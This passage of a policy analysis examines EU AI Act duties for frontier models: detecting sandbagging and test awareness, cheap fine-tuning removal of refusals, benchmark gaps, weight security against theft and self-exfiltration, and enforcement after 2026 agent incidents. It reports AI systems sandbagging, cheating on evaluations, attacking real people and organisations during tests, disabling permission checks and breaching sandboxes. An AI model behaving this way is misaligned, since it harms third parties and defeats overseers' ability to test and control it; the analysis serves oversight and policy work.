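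AISI has tried to detect sandbagging with a monitor that reads what the model writes and with a probe, a small classifier trained to spot signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Probes worked well on small models. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods became less accurate, partly because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from genuine mistakes. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests from before the end of 2025 and found none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming. That result is now old, and such a search can find only reasoning that a model writes down.

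Developers could train a model to stop mentioning tests, but this might only hide its awareness of being tested. The Code gives a similar problem as its example of a limitation that signatories must report: training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model recognised the test, so a signatory should not dismiss it for that reason. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that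 evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure, whatever the model wrote about simulations.

Test results can also overstate a model's capabilities, because a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 searched online for the answers and tried to decrypt the evaluation data. Sandbagging and cheating distort a score in opposite directions, but testers can't assume that they cancel out, so they have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

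### When anyone can download the weights

The attack times and costs above apply to models that run on a company's own servers. Downloadable (open-weight) models are much easier to attack. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and its experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke the poorly defended closed ones.

Fine-tuning attacks cost so little that the price would hardly deter anyone. For the 200-billion-parameter example model in the first section, training on ten million more tokens would take just under seven chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $20. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because the attacker needs several chips to hold the model and may not succeed the first time.

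The provider can't recall published weights, so it can't correct mistakes in them. A jailbreak found a year after release will keep working on every existing copy.

Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive tampering. They can try to train a model so that further training does not easily undo its refusals, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has less to unlock. AISI reports limited progress in safeguarding open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work. It has seen early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent a model from learning dangerous capabilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective this is in practice.

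Attackers could train the model on the filtered-out material or supply it in documents for the model to read while it answers. They would first have to find and recognise the right material, which is a real obstacle for an amateur but less of one for a trained biologist. Filtering is therefore most useful against amateurs, who would gain most from the model's help.

A provider that plans to publish the weights should therefore rely mainly on capability tests, run after testers have removed the model's refusals and put serious effort into fine-tuning it. If the model reaches a dangerous capability tier in those tests, it is hard to see how any safeguard test could justify the release.

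Open models also limit what the safeguards of closed models can achieve. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A strong safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay the misuse of a given cyber capability by only about half a year. Even a temporary safeguard is valuable, because defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerable software.

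### What public benchmarks leave out

Red-teaming is expensive and hard to reproduce, so providers might prefer public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined how well some of the best-known benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

They reviewed the documentation of five large developers, selected five of the benchmarks used in it, and added the newer Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Almost 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A language model then sorted the questions by the Code's categories, and the researchers prepared a sample of 597 questions, labelled by human experts, to check the model's sorting.

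On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state false information as fact (hallucination), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. All other categories combined, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, accounted for about 7%. Prandi and colleagues found no questions at all on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to loss of control.

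The study's result depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers selected. General knowledge exams were not designed to measure whether a model can copy itself to another server. The researchers listed a specialised biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not analyse it. AISI also has a self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, on which the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The study therefore shows that a provider can't meet its duties with the usual general benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out that suitable tests exist.

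Later work supports this reading, since the public benchmarks that Emmerson and colleagues used cover all four of the Code's compulsory risks. But the researchers point out that providers usually choose and combine benchmarks internally, and that most leaderboards publish a final score without showing which tests produced it. A provider could nominally cover all four risks by choosing the easiest test for each.

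Even with better coverage, benchmarks would not measure robustness. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability and size. In AISI's competition data, general ability was almost unrelated to resistance to attack. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by building a more capable model that is no harder to jailbreak.

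### Does the Code require proof?

A supporter of the Code could reply that it doesn't require proof that a safeguard is robust. It lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only as one example of a possible mitigation. It calls for state-of-the-art methods, a safety margin and monitoring after release. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess completely. On this view, the Code is designed this way because testing has limits.

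Monitoring compensates for much of what tests miss, at least for models on the provider's own servers. The Code's examples include rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. A provider can also watch for suspicious accounts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, as in the example above, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account suspended, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 63% to about 9%. With ten accounts, it rises back to 61%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

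Monitoring also comes too late for some harms. If a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, suspending the account afterwards does not take them back. Fixes also need testing. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 after AISI's jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm whether the changes worked. Because the Code requires signatories to assess whether their mitigations work as planned, a signatory should test the version it will release, even if testing a late fix delays the launch.

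The reply is much less convincing for downloadable models. The provider can still learn of misuse from public forums, but it can do little about copies that people have downloaded. Nearly all the protection has to come from the assessment before release, so the safety margin has to be much wider.

For hosted models, the evidence gives some idea of what margin would be reasonable. AISI's experts broke every system they tested, so a signatory should assume that a skilled attacker will get through its safeguards, and estimate how long that would take, how many people could do it and how much harm they could do with the model's answers. Signatories have much less evidence for setting a margin for loss of control. Developers can't calculate how much margin to allow for test awareness until they measure how it changes a model's behaviour.

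## How well must a provider protect its model against theft and leakage?

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters and account checks, and can cheaply remove its refusals by fine-tuning it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) adds that the provider loses control over who uses the model and for what.

Thieves might prefer a model's weights to a company's other secrets because the weights combine the results of the company's computing power, data and research, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the US research organisation RAND. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running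 cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Weights are also easier to protect than most other secrets. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it and many colleagues need to know it.

### The Security Goal

Signatories to the Code promise in Commitment 6 to provide the "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that Article 55 requires, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. The commitment covers the model's whole lifecycle, including before release.

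A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security must withstand. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". When setting the goal, the signatory has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

The glossary by Samwald and colleagues sets the minimum for outside attackers at roughly the capability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

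The definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees, senior managers, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. It also covers accidental leaks.

### How the minimum compares with RAND's levels

The outside attacker described in the Code closely matches one of five attacker categories that RAND developed with help from 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. For each category, RAND defined a security level (SL) at which a system can probably stop such attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the categories.

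| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 experienced specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
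| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The Code's minimum therefore resembles SL3. The wording is nearly the same apart from the currency, and RAND also puts insiders in this category. The Code cites the RAND report as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security with in the Model Report.

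The minimum does not cover state attackers, who are much stronger. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years, while an operation of the kind SL4 is meant to stop takes about 100. A state can also intercept communications and give its hackers legal cover. Of the 38 attack methods RAND examined, eight were probably infeasible for attackers in the lowest three categories but feasible for those in the top two.

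A signatory must still include states in its Security Goal if it expects them to attack. The provider of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no intelligence service is interested, but under the Code the signatory decides this first. The AI Office can question that judgement, because the Model Report must describe the Security Goal and how the security mitigations meet it.

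### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 lists security objectives, with at least one measure for each.

To keep thieves out of their networks, signatories must require multi-factor authentication and strong passwords, and use 802.1x, a standard that requires a device to identify itself before it can connect. They also need a "zero trust" architecture, which checks requests even when they come from inside the network. Email filters, prompt software updates and rules for portable devices block other common ways in. The rules for portable devices are important because an attacker can take full remote control of a device with a $180 USB cable that RAND mentions.

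To keep a thief from finding a readable copy of the weights, the signatory must keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores them, with alerts if someone copies them to a device the signatory doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. It may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory. It must also limit data centre access to people who need to be there, and inspect the site for intruders and unauthorised devices.

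Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the processor has to work with the decrypted numbers. Confidential computing reduces this weakness by using hardware to isolate the data during use and to provide evidence of which software is running. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine should then be unable to read the weights. Appendix 4 of the Code requires confidential computing "as appropriate". RAND includes it only at SL4, so the Code can go beyond SL3 on this point.

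Some staff and programs need to use the weights without being able to copy them. The signatory must authorise each of them explicitly, review the list at least every six months, and check the software for vulnerabilities. It must also harden these interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. At two bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes:

- Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes just over five minutes.
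- With a limit of one megabyte a second, enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text, copying it takes more than four and a half days.

The limit gives the security team days to notice the theft. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights. At half a byte per parameter, copying would take a little over a day. A thief could also use several servers at once, so the company also needs a limit on the total across servers.

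### Insiders, including the model itself

Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. They must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of personnel.

Signatories must put their models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits what the model can reach. Sandboxes can fail, as they did when OpenAI's models attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

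Appendix 4 also covers sabotage, which RAND's report leaves out. Signatories must check training data for signs of tampering, because an attacker who alters the data may be able to plant hidden behaviour in the model without stealing anything.

An AI agent can do damage without hostile intent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee had given an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other computing jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, so staff noticed only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents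 from skipping the checks.

### Who checks the security?

Signatories must test their own defences through frequent red-teaming, which here means simulated break-ins, not attempts to jailbreak the model. They must also give third parties a secure way to report problems and run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities in public-facing systems. Intrusion detection tools must cover all networks and devices, and a security team must respond to the alerts.

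The Code is less strict about outside reviews of security than about outside tests of the model. The objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own security team good enough could argue that it needs no outside review. RAND makes external reviews mandatory from SL2 upwards. At SL3 it adds an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A separate RAND report on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors counts verification among the four elements critical to compliance. The AI Office should expect an outside review from every signatory.

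Appendix 4 omits two other SL3 measures that RAND recommends, which are that more than one person approve sensitive access to the weights and that suppliers' security match the company's own. But a signatory can't rely on the list alone, because Measure 6.2 requires security mitigations that meet the Security Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4. If ten professionals could get in through a careless supplier, the signatory has not met its goal, even if it has implemented every listed measure.

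### Replacing a listed measure

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its digital infrastructure is different. A company that runs its models on rented cloud servers might keep its encryption keys in the cloud operator's dedicated key-management hardware instead of on a Trusted Platform Module. The company would have to explain in the Model Report how this prevents unauthorised access to the weights equally well.

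This flexibility is sensible, since attackers change their methods and a fixed list would soon be outdated. It also makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can see at once whether a company uses 802.1x, but needs to understand the whole network to judge whether something else keeps intruders out just as well. A signatory must still meet every objective, so it can't replace protection against insiders with a better firewall.

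### Two limits on the commitment

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model than one already available for free.

The Code doesn't explain how to compare models' capabilities. A closed model might be worse than the best open one at mathematics and programming but better at designing pathogens. Such a model should not qualify for the exemption, because signatories accept that the Code must be interpreted in light of its aim to reduce systemic risks. The comparison is also between individual versions of models. If a company fine-tunes an unremarkable model to find software vulnerabilities, it may have to protect that version even if the original is exempt.

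More closed models will become exempt from the Code's protection requirements as open models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's open-weight models are catching up with the United States. If open models keep catching up at the pace AISI measured on cyber tasks, a closed model whose only dangerous capabilities are in cyber might need protection under the Code for little more than half a year.

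Few companies could relax their security much, because their newest models usually share staff and infrastructure with the older ones, and stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The exemption also exists only in the Code, so Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model, although the adequate level for an outclassed model may be low.

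The commitment also ends when the weights become publicly available for download or the signatory securely deletes them. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding individual copies of a published model. Before publishing a model's weights, a company must protect them and decide that the risks of publication are acceptable.

The Code doesn't specify who has to make the weights available, so read literally, Commitment 6 would also end if a thief posted them on a public website. Every weaker closed model would then become exempt too, so one serious leak could release several companies from the commitment. This is logical for theft, because the damage is already done. The company whose model leaked would still have to reassess the risks and report the breach to the AI Office, normally within five days of becoming aware of it.

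### What providers say about their own security

Companies rarely state which RAND level they have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were far behind. If so, many companies did not yet meet the Code's minimum when it was two months from publication. The estimate is informal and a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of where those companies stand now.

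Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. In its report on the measures, it wrote that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Its earlier policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders as well as those working for a state, according to the policy's change history on the company's website.

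The protections described in Anthropic's August 2026 report cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet withstand such attackers. The report lists ten security controls, including bandwidth limits, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted limitations of six of these controls from the public version.

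This scope appears narrower than the Code's minimum. The Code makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, and its examples include senior researchers and infiltrators from industrial espionage operations, who may well be sophisticated. Anthropic has signed the Code, and the Security Goal it gives the AI Office may be broader than its ASL-3 standard. If it isn't, Anthropic will have to explain why the goal appears to fall short of the Code's minimum.

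### Known leaks and thefts

According to RAND, at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time have irreversibly leaked. It cites a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to be publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because advanced intruders often go undetected for years, and national security experts told RAND that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

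Several known incidents did not involve weights. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip designs. Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* that documents about an unreleased Anthropic model leaked in March 2026.

In a more relevant case in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's API. The key gave access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody accessed any weights. The contractors gained access through suppliers, a route that Appendix 4 does not specifically address.

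Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which requires only the model's outputs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND lists distillation as a method of attack. Most of the measures in Appendix 4 would do little against it because they protect the model's weights.

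Anthropic's defences shorten and paraphrase the reasoning that users can see, which makes the text less useful for training another model. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced how much a copycat model gained in programming and cyber tasks, but results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. It also expects closing such routes to make stealing the weights more attractive.

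### Is the minimum high enough?

Several experts want companies to prepare for much stronger attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach the highest level. Nevo warns that AI will also make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

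The warning about AI points to a weakness in the Code's minimum, which defines an attacker's strength by the number of human professionals. Three people with good AI agents may now be able to do the work of ten, so more groups may reach the level that signatories must withstand, and a team of ten with the same agents may exceed it. The AI Office could address this by treating AI-assisted teams as "expected threat actors".

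Repeated attacks can defeat a system that meets one of RAND's security levels, because meeting a level means the system will probably stop an operation, not that it will stop every one. If a company's security stops 90% of attacks at a given level, and ten groups attack independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year. They have many other targets, but even a few attempts on the same AI company would create a worrying chance that one succeeds.

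The main argument for a modest minimum is the burden that stricter security would place on companies. SL3 already requires a provider to withstand an attack by ten professionals, and the levels above it would change how a company works. At SL4, RAND calls for isolated storage for the weights, specialised hardware for every external interface, and audits of the code on all hardware. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and warns that strict separation of information between teams would reduce productivity prohibitively. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the protection of research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights. They conclude that a company can probably reach level 3 within a normal corporate structure, but that levels 4 and 5 require major sacrifices and perhaps government help.

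The Code therefore lets signatories introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable, and its principle of proportionality links the effort to the risk. The RAND study of other industries also treats proportionality as a guiding principle. Proportionality is a good argument against requiring SL4 for every model above 10^25 FLOP, since many of them will soon be far from the frontier. The argument is much weaker for the few models that could seriously help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, because states have the most reason to steal those.

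Staging also works only if companies start early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top security levels to start planning now, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years. A company that waits until its model is dangerous will have to delay the model or run it with inadequate protection. The AI Office can spot this problem in advance because the Code requires signatories to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier and to account for expected capabilities in their Security Goal. The AI Office has good reason to question a company that forecasts a much more dangerous model within a year but plans to protect it only against criminals.

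## How are the duties enforced, and what did the AI agent incidents of 2026 test?

If a provider's Security Goal or risk tiers look too weak, the AI Office can ask for an explanation, and the European Commission has been able to use stronger powers since 2 August 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools) had broken into other organisations' systems during internal tests. These incidents became the first real case under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them.

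### From a question to a fine

The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities can't open their own cases. The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91, which must state its purpose and set a deadline. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wants to stay in "constructive dialogue" with the companies it supervises. The Commission can still fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

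Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to judge compliance when the information it has obtained is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require mitigations only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act attaches no such condition to withdrawal, a harsher measure, though withdrawal too must be necessary and appropriate. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

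The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The EUR 15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below EUR 500 million. For a company with turnover of EUR 30 billion, the maximum is EUR 900 million. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a provider can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce them.

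### What an evaluation can reach

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the European Commission's evaluations and proceedings work. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The access can cover APIs, internal interfaces, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it.

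The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which is more than OpenAI gave its outside evaluators in the November 2026 pilots. The provider must also ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. A system that suspended the Commission's account after a few questions about nerve agents would presumably be such a constraint.

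The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Like the Code's limits on storing external evaluators' inputs and outputs, this keeps the provider from training on the test questions. But the provider then has no record of its own to use in disputing a result. It has to rely on the Commission's file, which it can't see until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings.

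Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all worked inside OpenAI in 2026 and know more than most about how such a company tests its models. The rule does not automatically exclude them, and the Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

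### Opening and closing a case

The Commission can send requests, evaluate a model and order measures without opening formal proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish.

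The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuous, the day it ends. Each request for information about the conduct restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission could therefore impose a fine for a July 2026 break-in until July 2036, or later if the case went to court.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, and the Commission must find prima facie evidence of an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. A provider given such an order could therefore argue that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power, although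 Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability.

The Commission has two main ways of learning about problems. It has created confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Companies must also report serious incidents.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the initial report, which normally run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

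| What the model was involved in | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

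A company has 10 days to report a death but only 2 to report a power failure, probably because damaged infrastructure goes on causing harm until someone repairs it, so an early warning is more useful. The Act sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems.

The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a reporting template for providers of systemic-risk models, described in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by act legal. For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay", but it would need a good reason to take much longer than a signatory.

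The deadlines depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may have more time than one that monitors them well. The Code partly offsets this by requiring signatories to look for incidents. It also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their Frameworks and update their Model Reports. A company may therefore have to change its risk assessment after an incident too minor to report.

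### The incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

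Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. Both companies informed EU officials. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

An earlier OpenAI incident became public only because outside security researchers published it. In May, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

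Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but not of the RubyGems incident or its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Hennis writes that OpenAI did report the forum use, but Euractiv seems more reliable because it had followed the matter with the Commission. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

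The reporting duty may not have covered either incident. For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property, and a website full of messages from AI agents is unlikely to qualify. The RubyGems incident is harder to classify. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and a four-day freeze at a registry that many programmers rely on is a real disruption. But OpenAI says it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws, which makes it harder to call the incident a cyberattack. Given that doubt, reporting it would have been the safer choice.

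*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement on 16 July, for example, the Code gave it until 21 July to send the initial report.

American law may not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. But Arnold and Llerena show that three of the four kinds of incident in these laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would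 be hard to establish for the break-in.

### Two rounds of questions

The Commission has sent two sets of information requests, which press reports sometimes mix up. The general requests went out on 24 August. They asked how providers protect their models against security threats, allow independent testing and monitor their models after release, and some questions concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the requests did not cover every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

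The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. In her opening remarks, she said the August requests had asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Panel members warned her that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

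After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to a second set of requests, which went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's published account does not mention a similar request to Google.

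The confusion began on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Those topics match the August requests, which went to many more companies. Euronews also reported that the AI Office had asked the two companies for more information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. That description fits the second set of requests.

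On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed it on the first enforcement actions, and members discussed their future work on evaluations and on each of the main risks. The panel can send formal alerts that could lead to an evaluation, but the Commission's report of the meeting mentions none.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced proceedings, and opening them would not mean that it had found a breach.

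### Does the Act apply to tests before release?

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests.

Two paragraphs of Article 2 could support him. Paragraph 6 excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion probably won't help OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop models mainly to sell access to them.

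Paragraph 8 is much more useful to them because it excludes research, testing and development activity regarding models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". An internal test of an unreleased model fits those words closely. Similarly, under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

Paragraph 8's exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't apply to an accident during a laboratory test, even if the agent attacks a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

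An anonymous Commission official quoted by Euronews accepted part of Scannell's argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. On this view, the case against Anthropic could depend on where its three victims operate, which may be why the Commission asked whether the EU was affected.

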